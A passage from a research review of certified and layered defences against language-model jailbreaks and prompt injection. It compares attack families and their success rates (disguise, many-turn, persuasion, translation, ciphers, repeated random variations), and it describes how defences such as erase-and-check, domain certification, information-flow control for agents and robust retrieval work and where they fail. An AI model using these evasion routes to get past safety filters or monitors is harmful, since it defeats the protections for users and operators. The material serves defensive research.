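| Very long context | Usually, near the end | Thousands added | No | No |
| Many turns | Often in no single message | No fixed starting text | No | No |

The erasure certificate fully covers a real attack, the added suffix, if the filter recognises the bare request and the suffix is within the length limit. The certificate has to hold for every length up to that limit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. This defence may withstand suffixes of exactly two tokens, but if the attacker adds only one, it also deletes the last token of the request.

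Role-play and very long contexts often leave the request intact but surround it with other text. A filter could in principle find the request by checking every unbroken passage of the prompt. If a request of 12 tokens sits inside a story of 200, the prompt has 212 tokens and 212 × 213 / 2 = 22,578 such passages, one of which is the bare request. If the filter recognises the bare request, it is guaranteed to catch it inside a story of any length.

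The difficulty is false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand would raise about 23 alarms on an innocent prompt of the same length. It would also block a news report that quotes a threat, because the threat looks harmful on its own. Checking so many passages is also slow, but a faster computer would not stop the filter from blocking such reports.

Deleting words cannot recover a request that the attacker has translated, encrypted or reworded. A developer could instead compute a certificate around the rewritten prompt, but it would be useful only if the detector already recognised that prompt as harmful, which the attacker is trying to prevent. Conversations of many turns are even harder to cover, because each message may be harmless and the harm may lie in the sequence. A better proof that uses the same measure of distance would not help against these kinds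 of jailbreak.

### Which families succeed now

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025. The table gives the success rates of seven of these attacks, averaged over all ten models and separately for OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the most resistant models overall.

| Attack | General type | Average | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
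| ReNeLLM | Request disguised as a harmless task | 66.6% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| ActorBreaker | Many turns | 61.4% | 53.0% | 35.5% |
| LLM-Adaptive | Token search combined with changed wording | 57.7% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| PAP | Persuasion | 48.6% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Multijail | Translation | 29.7% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| CipherChat | Ciphers | 27.4% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| BON | Small random changes to the text | 18.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

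The two most successful attacks are far outside what either certificate covers. LLM-Adaptive is the closest of the seven to an adversarial suffix. It almost always failed on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though neither had a certificate, but it succeeded in 99 percent of cases on DeepSeek-v3 and 95 percent on Qwen3-235B. Protection against optimised tokens would address a real weakness in those two models, but a suffix certificate would cover only part of this attack because the attacker also changes the wording around the request.

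The ranking of the other families is less certain. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation, which included ciphers and foreign languages, ranked first at 62.3 percent, and hypothetical framing was second at 53.4 percent. Role-play reached 14.0 percent, and most of that came from one model, Mistral-7B.

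But Niloy and Rahaman's judge, another language model, counted partly harmful answers as successes and rated only 7.1 percent of the replies to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful. They have not yet validated the judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The study therefore gives little reason to rank obfuscation above the attacks that did best in Xu and colleagues' tests.

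A low success rate may also have causes unrelated to safety. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasive prompts in several Indian languages and found that models were easier to jailbreak in English and Hindi, which they handle well. In some of the other languages, attacks often failed because the models had a poor command of the language. Success rates in those languages could rise as models become more fluent.

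The low figure for small random changes understates the danger because an attacker can keep trying. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) studied attacks that make many random variations of the same request. He adjusted the variations so that 1 to 5 percent of single attempts succeeded on average, then made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The share of requests that got through at least once kept rising with the number of attempts. If a request had a 2 percent chance of getting through on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 87 percent. Biroli worked with open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to the embeddings, but he found that his model of the attack also held for changes to characters.

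Certificates have a clear advantage against repeated attempts. A proof covers every variation in the perturbation set, so 10,000 attempts inside that set are no more dangerous than one. An attacker who scrambles letters throughout a prompt will usually exceed a limit of two or three edits, but researchers can at least count spelling changes. A certificate designed for misspellings that leave the words recognisable might cover many more of them without also covering harmless requests.

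In tests, detectors without certificates cover more families of attacks. Xu and colleagues evaluated Hidden State Guard, which examines a model's internal activity before it answers, on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It reduced the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96 percent on both models, including the persuasion attack and ReNeLLM. The reduction was only 32 percent on Mistral-7B and 46 percent on Llama-3-8B against ActorBreaker, and 20 and 49 percent against the translation attack. Nobody has proved that the better results will hold against new attacks, and attackers have defeated similar detectors before. But the test shows that a detector can recognise many harmful requests whose wording is much further from the original than any certified radius covers.

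## Guarantees about outputs and systems instead of prompts

Some researchers try to guarantee limits on what a system can write or do, whatever text it receives. These guarantees don't require a prompt to stay close to an original, so they avoid the objection that a jailbreak has no original prompt. The researchers still have to state what must not happen. Because "harmful" has no formal definition, they usually prove something easier, such as that a chatbot keeps to its topic or that an email cannot trigger a payment.

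### A guide model that never reads the prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) study chatbots built for a single purpose. In their example, a health chatbot declines to help with tax fraud until the user adds an adversarial suffix. They want to guarantee that the probability of an off-topic reply stays below a limit for every possible prompt.

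The VALID method combines a large general-purpose model, which receives the prompt, with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The guide model doesn't receive the prompt and only calculates how probable a reply is as a piece of text on that topic.

1. The large model writes a reply y to the prompt x. Its probability of writing that reply is L(y|x).
2. The guide calculates its own probability for the same reply, G(y).
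3. The system returns the reply if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise the large model tries again, and after T failed attempts the system declines to answer.

The guarantee is that, for every prompt x,

probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

On any one attempt, the system returns y only if the large model writes it and the test accepts it. The test accepts y only if the large model's probability of writing it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so this limit also applies to the probability that the system returns y on that attempt. Over T attempts, the probability is at most T times this limit. The bound does not depend on the prompt because the guide does not receive the prompt as input.

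Suppose the large model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The ratio of the large model's probability to the guide's is then 2 per token for the on-topic reply and 10 for the off-topic one. With k = 2, the test allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the first reply and rejects the second. With a single attempt, the probability of returning the off-topic reply is at most (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 1 in 10^14, whatever the prompt. An attacker might find a prompt that makes the large model almost certain to write the off-topic reply, but that raises the ratio, so the test still rejects it. The reply can pass the test only if the prompt makes the large model very unlikely to write it.

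In the medical test, the large model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model trained on PubMedQA, a biomedical question-answering dataset. The off-topic samples came from a general question-answering dataset with its medical categories removed. The system had to refuse 15 percent of the medical answers to bring the bound below 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic sample. Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA benchmark scores, counting an answer only if the large model was right and the system would accept the full answer.

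| Bound on each off-topic sample | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

The stricter guarantee therefore reduced the number of correct answers by just over a third. The guide alone would avoid these refusals, but it answers questions much worse than the combined system.

### Many unlikely replies can add up

Emde and colleagues consider a chatbot that receives ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. The chatbot receives about 315 million requests a year, so they recommend a bound of roughly 1 in a billion. The calculation works for one particular reply, but somebody who wants help with tax fraud doesn't care about the exact wording. If a reply has 40 places where either of two words would do, it has more than a trillion versions. At 1 in a billion each, their bounds add up to about 1,100,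 which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the total chance of a forbidden reply would require adding up the bounds for all such replies. They call this intractable, because the number of replies grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. Instead, they certify the worst reply in a finite test set.

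Their formula does show what the total depends on. For forbidden replies of N tokens, the bounds add up to

2^(kN) × T × (probability that the guide itself would write a forbidden reply of N tokens).

In the medical test, the threshold that best separated medical from other replies was k = 5.35, which allows a factor of about 41 per token. For 20 tokens, the factor is about 10^32, so the total is informative only if the guide, writing freely, would produce a forbidden reply of that length less than once in 10^32 attempts. A model trained only on medical text might be that unlikely to explain tax fraud, but nobody could confirm it by sampling.

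A bound on each individual reply is more useful when the harm lies in one particular text. Emde and colleagues adapted their method from work on copyright, where the worry is often that a model will reproduce a protected passage. The bound is less useful against instructions for a bomb, which are dangerous in any wording.

VALID may still be a good filter. At the threshold of 5.35 it rejected 99 percent of the off-topic samples and only 1 percent of the medical ones. But these rates were measured on ordinary text, and the guarantee does not ensure that they hold for replies that an attacker seeks out.

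Each bound holds for every prompt, so the method covers even attacks that don't resemble an original prompt. Certifying the topic avoids having to define "harmful" but leaves harmful replies on the permitted topic uncovered. Emde and colleagues concede that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could still recommend a dangerous dose. Because the guide doesn't use the question, a tax chatbot might also answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow topic on which to train a guide.

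### Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails or make payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to the attacker.

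The FIDES system labels all data by whether its source is trusted and by who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces of data inherits the restrictions of all of them. Before each consequential tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels and blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it.

Applied naively, this rule would also block the summary, because the agent has to read untrusted emails to write it. FIDES therefore stores the emails in a variable that the planning model cannot read. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and puts its summary in another variable. The planning model then sends that variable's contents to the manager without reading them. A malicious email can distort the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or cause a second message.

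This protection does not depend on how persuasive the hidden instructions are, or on whether any model recognises them. It covers only direct flows of data, so someone who sees which tools the agent uses might still infer a little about confidential information. Costa and colleagues think blocking such inferences would make agents too restricted to be useful.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks. It also completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner under enforced rules when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

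CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates planning from reading untrusted text. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program, which the system runs under similar checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking in *The LLMbda Calculus*. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when secret data cause the program to change it, but not when they cause the program to skip the change. An attacker could therefore learn from an unchanged variable that a bank balance exceeds some amount.

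To close such gaps, they designed a small programming language for agents. They used the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem that secret or untrusted data cannot influence protected results unless the program explicitly reclassifies it. The theorem also covers agents that write and run their own code. They compared Randori, an agent written in this language, with their own reruns of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-5.2.

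| System | Without attacks | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% | 30% |

There are only 16 different tasks, so the figures without attacks are uncertain by about 20 points or more in either direction, which is too much to show that Randori is more useful than CaMeL with its checks off. The drop in usefulness from CaMeL's checks is clearer under attack, although not all of those reruns finished.

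Attacks on Randori succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models, but in two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. With CaMeL's checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs on two models. On this benchmark, then, keeping the planning model away from untrusted text prevented most attacks, and the checks mainly added the guarantee and protection in a few remaining cases.

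In both of Randori's failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of the whole approach, because the user had told the agent to obey the file. Forbidding the agent to reclassify untrusted data blocks the attack but also makes the legitimate task impossible. Under that rule, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

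*APPA* (2026) tries to reduce a related problem. Under strict tracking, a single untrusted document can leave an agent unable to act for the rest of its task. Earlier designs abort when this happens, but the proposed system inspects such documents in a separate, confined process and offers the agent permitted ways to continue.

These designs avoid two of the sceptics' premises. Injected text may take any form, and the forbidden event is defined exactly, for example as a payment made under the influence of untrusted text. But the designs achieve this by excluding users who try to jailbreak the model. Costa and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy and treat replies to the user as inconsequential. A user who asks for bomb instructions and receives them has broken no rule about data flow. Developers could apply the checks to replies too, but the labels record where text came from and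 who may read it, not whether it is dangerous.

### Answers computed one document at a time

Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on them, so an attacker who plants a false or malicious page can influence the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limit this influence by having the model answer from each document or small group of documents separately and then combining the answers.

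The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a search returns ten passages, and the attacker has replaced the lowest-ranked one with a malicious passage. The model answers the question ten times, using one passage each time, and the most common answer wins. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to "Everest" and three to "K2", the attacker can raise "K2" to four votes at most. "Everest" therefore wins whatever the malicious passage's length or instructions, because that passage affects only one vote.

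Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG can count keywords instead. It counts each keyword at most once per answer and gives the frequent ones to the model, which writes the final answer from them. Suppose the system keeps keywords that appear in at least three answers, and the attacker controls one answer. Keywords in three or more genuine answers are always kept and those in fewer than two are always dropped, so the attacker can only affect keywords that appear in exactly two. If there are four of these, there are 2^4 = 16 possible sets of keywords. The certifier has the model write an answer from each set and records the worst result, so 16 tests cover infinitely many possible malicious passages.

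Xiang and colleagues mainly tested RobustRAG with one malicious passage among ten. On the RealtimeQA dataset, it answered 71 percent of questions correctly without an attack, and 38 percent were certifiably correct under any attack within the limit. Ordinary retrieval answered 69 percent correctly without an attack and had no certified accuracy. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

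This certificate holds for any wording of an attack, but only up to a limited number of corrupted passages. That limit has the realistic justification Gilmer and colleagues asked for, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a trusted search engine. The protection fails if the attacker does control them, or if only one genuine passage contains the answer. Certification also requires the correct answer, so the 38 percent figure describes a test set and does not show a user whether a particular live answer is safe. The guarantee covers the accuracy of answers to honest questions and does not extend to users who request something harmful.

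### A judge inside the proof

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual restriction to small input changes but applies the certificate to free-text output. It studies models that read an image together with a text prompt. An attacker can alter the image slightly so that the model complies with a harmful request in the text.

The method makes many noisy copies of the image, leaves the text unchanged and collects a reply for each copy. A second language model labels each reply harmful or harmless. Because there are only two labels, the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived for image classifiers applies.

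The judge makes mistakes, which affect the guarantee. Let p be the true share of harmless replies, q the share that the judge labels harmless, and ε the judge's error rate. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and therefore p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If the judge labels 90 percent of replies harmless and errs 5 percent of the time, the true share of harmless replies is 94.4 percent. When the share labeled harmless, q, is above one half, correcting for the judge's errors can only raise it. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe estimate even if the error rate is unknown, provided that it is below 50 percent.

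That conclusion depends on the judge being equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless replies. Suppose only 40 percent of the replies are harmless, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels 30 percent of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the replies harmless, with an overall error rate of 18 percent. The theorem would certify a harmless majority even though 60 percent of the replies are harmful. Without the assumption about errors, the proof shows only that the judge's majority label will not change.

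Seferis and colleagues' method takes much less computation than Chen and colleagues' text certificates. With 100 noisy images, certification took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors and gave about half the radius that 10,000 images would give. But the guarantee covers only small changes to a given image, while a real user can upload any picture and rewrite the request. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the text for future work. The objection that free text has no fixed set of labels doesn't apply to their method, but the guarantee still depends on an original input and on how the judge defines harm.

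### Proofs about the program around the model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proves properties of the ordinary computations around a language model, not of the model itself. An agent proposes an action in a fixed format, and a program checked in Lean decides whether the action meets the stated conditions. In a test on a controlled file system, this program blocked 67 percent of injected unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns. It did not block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. The proofs were valid, but the program fell short of Koomullil's 95 percent target because the conditions it enforced were incomplete. The log of missed attacks showed which conditions needed extending.

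Another of these certificates compares the claims in an answer with the retrieved documents and blocks the answer if the documents contradict too much of it. In a test with planted contradictions, it caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of the other answers. But a model has to split the answer into claims and decide whether a document contradicts each one, and the proof takes those judgements as given. Koomullil also revised the hypotheses over several versions before this test, so the result needs independent replication.

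Each certificate names such assumptions, so a user can see which judgements the proof relies on. This partly answers Cullen and colleagues' complaint that the word "certified" misleads people. Koomullil does not intend the framework for creative writing or open-ended generation, so it leaves out the general-purpose chatbots that jailbreakers usually attack.

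## What research each side recommends

The guarantees for agents and retrieval systems do not protect a general-purpose chatbot from its own user. Some researchers want to close that gap with better certificates. Others would first narrow the problem enough to measure progress on it, or would choose what to certify based on what the people who run these systems need. Companies increasingly rely on several filters at once, without a proof for any of them.

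### More information for the proof

Chen and colleagues' certificates are already the largest that can be proved from one number, the share of copies that the detector flags as harmful. To find the worst detector consistent with that number, they treat the task as packing a bag. Each possible copy takes up space equal to its probability under the original request and adds weight equal to its probability under the attacker's version. The worst detector flags the copies that fill the bag up to the measured share with the least weight. That total weight is the share of copies that the detector is guaranteed to flag after the attack.

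Suppose the procedure masks each token with a probability of 10 percent, the detector flags 98 percent of the original text's masked copies, and the attacker replaces two tokens. At least one of the two original tokens is visible in 99 percent of those copies. The attacker's version can never produce these copies. A detector could reach 98 percent by flagging only these copies, and it would then miss every copy of the attacker's version, so no valid proof can cover two replacements.

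Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring the detector around several related prompts. The proof would look for the lowest value of

Σ f(z) × P(z | attacker's version)

among all detectors f that satisfy

Σ f(z) × P(z | x₁) = p₁, Σ f(z) × P(z | x₂) = p₂, and so on.

Here z runs over all possible copies, f(z) is the detector's score for a copy (1 if it flags the copy, 0 if not), and p₁ and p₂ are the shares measured around the reference prompts x₁ and x₂.

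In the example, suppose the second reference is the same request with both tokens already masked. If the detector flags 30 percent of its copies, it also flags 30 percent of the copies that the original and the attacker's version share, which make up 1 percent of the total. This guarantees a flagged share of at least 0.3 percent, far above the 0.0046 percent threshold in their experiments, so the certificate now covers this pair of tokens. A 12-token request has 66 such pairs, and the measurement has to succeed for all of them. It will fail for a pair that carries the whole harmful meaning, because an accurate detector flags hardly any copies with both tokens masked. Extra measurements would therefore help mainly with longer prompts, where current radii are well below the limit set by meaning.

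Nobody has tested this proposal on a language model, and Chen and colleagues warn that the enlarged problem may have no quick solution. Their other refinements have gained little. In theory, a detector that outputs only yes or no allows a tighter bound. However, the calculation can grow exponentially, and they did not use this bound in their experiments. They also proved that, at realistic noise levels, random replacement gives at least as large a radius as masking for the same vote share. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two radii differed in only one of the 12 cases they computed.

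They also want noise that depends on the text, so that the procedure can leave important words unchanged. The current proof is manageable because all prompts with the same number of changed tokens are equivalent, so one calculation covers them. If the noise treated words differently, these prompts would no longer be equivalent, and the proof would require finding the worst altered prompt among billions. An attacker might also influence which words the procedure protects. Chen and colleagues call this an open challenge.

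Their suggestion to measure distance in a way that is closer to meaning is the least developed. Tramèr and colleagues' hardness result rules out an easy perfect measure, though an imperfect one might still be better than counting tokens. Chen and colleagues expect the gap between attack results and certificates to narrow as both kinds of method improve. It would count against their programme if extra measurements on a set of natural long prompts left the radius at a few tokens, or raised it only by making the detector block harmless variants too.

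### Networks built to be certified

Mangal and colleagues recommend training the network with a Lipschitz limit rather than changing the proof method. Dividing the winning label's lead by this limit gives a certified radius almost immediately. They contrast this with proofs for networks not trained for certification, which in a 2021 competition could take five minutes per image and still settled at most 80 percent of cases on a small network.

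They expect accuracy, robustness and fast proofs to be compatible. Klas Leino, one of the eight authors, showed in 2023 that if inputs with different right answers are far enough apart, some function always classifies them correctly and has an exact certified radius. But training may not find such a function, and approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would require.

This method works less well on larger networks. The limit for a whole network is usually the product of the limits for its layers, so small overestimates multiply. If each layer's limit is 10 percent too high, the product is too high by a factor of 2.6 after 10 layers and about 17 after 30. With 30 layers, a true radius of 3 would give a certified radius of less than 0.2.

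The results so far come from images. Within a few years, Lipschitz methods raised the best certified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 by more than half, and certification became possible on ImageNet. Researchers have also modified the attention mechanism to limit how much its output can change when its input changes, but by 2023 networks with this modification had not outperformed ResNets, an older type of image network.

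In a language model, the certified radius would be a distance between token vectors, not a number of tokens. Suppose the radius is 3, the vector for "story" is 1 away from the vector for "plot", and the most distant token is 8 away. The certificate then covers the synonym but not an arbitrary token, so the method is better suited to word swaps than to gibberish suffixes. Leino's result also assumes a separation between classes that text often lacks. The programme would do little for chatbots if capping attention made a model much less useful, or if the cap were so loose that the certificate covered no swaps.

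### Problems small enough to measure

Schwinn and colleagues think the field should first find out whether it is making progress. In a typical jailbreak evaluation, researchers collect prompts about many kinds of harm, optimise an attack for a substitute goal, such as getting the model to start its answer by agreeing, and use another language model to judge the answers. Changing any of these steps can alter the result.

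They recommend testing one type of harm at a time. Some benchmarks count copyright violations as safety failures, although some models were never trained to avoid reproducing existing text. On a test with 80 requests for dangerous instructions and 20 for copyrighted passages, a model that refuses every dangerous request but reproduces every passage scores 80 percent. So does a model that reproduces no passages but answers 20 of the dangerous requests. A benchmark limited to slurs would avoid this confusion, and software can detect slurs far more reliably than it can judge harm in general.

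Their most inventive proposal is to train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The evaluator knows a successful input exists, so every failure to obtain the key shows a weakness in the attack. If an attack gets the key from 30 of 100 such models, it has missed a working input for each of the other 70. Image researchers could run a similar check by removing all limits on the attacker, but that check doesn't work for chatbots.

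Schwinn and colleagues also ask academics to concentrate on open models, which companies cannot change or withdraw in the middle of a study. They note that nobody has yet made even a model with 7 billion parameters robust. For proprietary models, they suggest that companies give researchers access to versions guaranteed to stay fixed for a set period. They also propose shared leaderboards that test defences against a broad set of documented attacks, and they want reviewers to discourage attacks without public code. They expect these measures to produce results that other teams can reproduce and build on.

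One of Schwinn and colleagues' reasons for wanting leaderboards has already weakened. Outside researchers broke more than 50 published defences for earlier models, and Schwinn and colleagues thought this was unlikely to happen with language models because attacks are slow and expensive. But Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 language model defences in the same year. A single study by a well-resourced team does not replace routine checking, though, and Schwinn and colleagues noted that existing benchmarks cover only part of what they ask for. They promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication and invited others to join in.

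Rando and colleagues make a similar recommendation but distinguish two purposes of research. In their view, papers on real security may attack vaguely defined targets if the potential harm is clear and immediate, while papers that aim at scientific understanding should study formal, well-defined problems. They want each paper to state its purpose and reviewers to judge it by that purpose.

They argue that researchers who fail at carefully limited problems have little hope of solving vague ones. This is their answer to the objection that the field has finally turned from toy problems to the real one, which is bound to be difficult. In response to the claim that newer models are harder to attack, they say that typical attacks may fail more often but worst-case security has barely improved.

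Both papers recommend working on formal subproblems and warn about unreliable evaluations. Schwinn and colleagues mainly simplify the output, by choosing a harm or a key that is easy to recognise. The examples that Rando and colleagues mention instead limit the input, to a prefix of fixed length or a few changes in a sentence. Certificates also need a limited input, so they fit these examples much better. Schwinn and colleagues want to reduce the incentive to break the newest commercial model, while Rando and colleagues still see value in showing that people can manipulate such a system.

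The main risk is that success on small problems won't carry over. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a case in which putting harmful requests into the past tense jailbroke most leading models. People, not an optimiser, discovered that trick, and they probably wouldn't have found it by working on a benchmark of slurs and hidden keys. If defences that ranked high on small problems did no better than others against human jailbreakers, that would be strong evidence against the approach.

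### Certification that starts from use

Cullen and colleagues, who criticized certificates because users may misread them, set out six open questions for researchers. The most concrete questions are about comparable costs, realistic data, other threat models and clear communication. By including "yet" in their title, they leave open the possibility that certificates could contribute to security.

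Published computing times are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues needed about 2,700 processor-hours for all their certificates together, and Seferis and colleagues needed about 11 processor-seconds for one image, but they used different processors, tasks and numbers of copies. The loss of protection from reducing computation is a more useful measure. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their results as if they had used 10,000 copies per prompt instead of a million, the average radius with masking fell from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens. A developer could therefore keep about 85 percent of the radius with a hundredth of the computation.

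A realistic dataset would go beyond 50 short requests and repeated copies of them. It would include jailbreaks that people have used and harmless prompts that look similar, since a larger radius may cause more false alarms on the harmless ones.

Research has progressed most on other threat models, such as *CERT-ED*'s edit distance and RobustRAG's cap on corrupted documents. RobustRAG's cap reflects how people use the system, but nobody has found a comparably natural limit for jailbreaks. If none exists, researchers who start from how people use chatbots might turn away from certifying prompts altogether.

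An experiment could settle whether certificates make operators complacent, which is now a matter of opinion. Researchers could show operators a detector's verdict, with or without a certificate, and ask whether they would switch off another safeguard. If the certificate made no difference, there would be much less reason to worry about complacency. Chen and colleagues provide a model for communicating a certificate's limits clearly. They state that their guarantees apply to a particular detector, type of noise, threshold and benchmark, do not cover insertions or deletions, and do not certify a deployed chatbot.

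### Layers of ordinary classifiers

Certified robustness competes for funding and adoption with systems that combine several imperfect safeguards. Schwinn and colleagues list prompt filters, detectors for harmful output, and monitoring of users, such as tracking how many requests they send. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues presented in 2025. The paper's subtitle describes a defence against universal jailbreaks (methods that work for many different requests) "across thousands of hours of red teaming". In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

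Schwinn and colleagues consider the results of classifiers that filter a chatbot's prompts and answers strong, and explain why they might succeed where earlier detectors failed. Detectors for altered images had to find changes too small to see, and the image classifier's output was a single label that did not reveal the attack. With a chatbot, another model can examine the meaning of the answer. If a role-play prompt asking for bomb instructions gets past the input filter, the output filter may still recognise the instructions in the answer. Neither filter needs the prompt to resemble an original prompt, so together they can address kinds of jailbreak that no limit on edits covers. An attacker can respond by asking for the answer in a cipher.

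The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. Suppose the input filter misses 10 percent of attacks, the chatbot answers half of those that reach it, and the output filter misses 10 percent of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 0.5 percent of attacks succeed. But an attacker who knows about all the layers will look for a prompt that gets past all of them, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama-3 and its filter for improbable text.

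Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users from harmful content, though they observe that most models still produce it under attack. They object that such systems become too complex and secret for outsiders to test properly. They add that past attempts to keep researchers from examining other technologies led to serious security breaches. Two of the four authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic, so the warning also applies to their own employer's approach.

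Many hours of outside testing provide useful evidence, but of a different kind from a certificate. If 100 independent teams try to break a system and all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of similar teams would succeed. This result covers every technique the teams thought of, including role-play and persuasion, but it is little evidence about better teams or techniques invented later. A certificate covers all future techniques, but only within a few tokens of the original request.

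Certification takes much more computation than ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier can process a prompt once. With Chen and colleagues' threshold, the smoothed detector can clear a harmless prompt with 99 percent confidence only if it checks 100,000 altered copies and flags none. Faster hardware would reduce the computing time for both methods but not the ratio between them.

To judge a layered system fairly, a buyer would need to know how often it stops attackers who know its design, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much computation it adds. Harmless requests are so common that even a low rate of false refusals matters. A service that receives a million of them a day would block 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1 percent. The strongest evidence against this programme would be a universal jailbreak that kept working after the developer had repaired the classifiers, or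 repairs that each increased the number of harmless requests refused.

### Rival demands and shared work

The programmes conflict most directly over randomness. Leaderboards for image models excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, including those that relied on randomness. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to focus on deterministic defences, but most certificates for large language models come from randomised smoothing. A leaderboard with the old rules would exclude most certified defences, while one that admitted them would have to rank systems whose robustness is hard to measure with current attacks. One solution would be to admit a randomised defence only if its developers report a certified lower bound on its robustness.

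The programmes also require different resources. Improving the proofs for existing detectors requires running a finished model many times. Lipschitz training requires a new model, which is expensive at the scale of a chatbot. Layered classifiers require people to find fresh examples of attacks. A company with a limited budget will probably prefer the classifiers, because it can use them against any kind of jailbreak as soon as someone discovers it.

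Some of the work would serve several programmes at once. Chen and colleagues suggest certifying that a model will not begin its answer with "sure", the opening that many suffix attacks try to produce. Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring attacks by almost the same quantity, the probability of an agreeable response. Researchers could take a small open model, limit the attacker to a fixed number of token changes, and bound that probability with both an attack and a certificate. The published attack and certificate results for chatbots do not bound the same quantity. The experiment would also be the kind of limited problem that Rando and colleagues call for, though it would not cover an attacker who aims for a different opening.

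A Lipschitz limit could connect the two programmes for better certificates. Chen and colleagues suggest adding such a limit to their proof as a further fact about the detector, to exclude contrived detectors that flag one copy and ignore a nearly identical one. Mangal and colleagues know how to train image networks with this property. Trying it on a detector is more realistic than trying it on a chatbot, because a detector can be a much smaller model and only has to choose between two labels.

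Certificates can also be one of several layers of defence. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their method with heuristic defences against long, human-written jailbreaks, and say that certified bounds should complement red teaming, monitoring, access controls and human oversight. For example, erase-and-check could guarantee that short suffixes never hide a request its filter recognises, while ordinary classifiers would handle role-play and persuasion. But each layer adds false refusals. If the certified filter blocks 1 percent of harmless prompts and the classifiers block a different 0.5 percent, the system refuses 1.5 percent in total. The certified layer is worth adding only if it stops enough attacks that the classifiers would miss, which a developer can test by switching it off and repeating the attacks.
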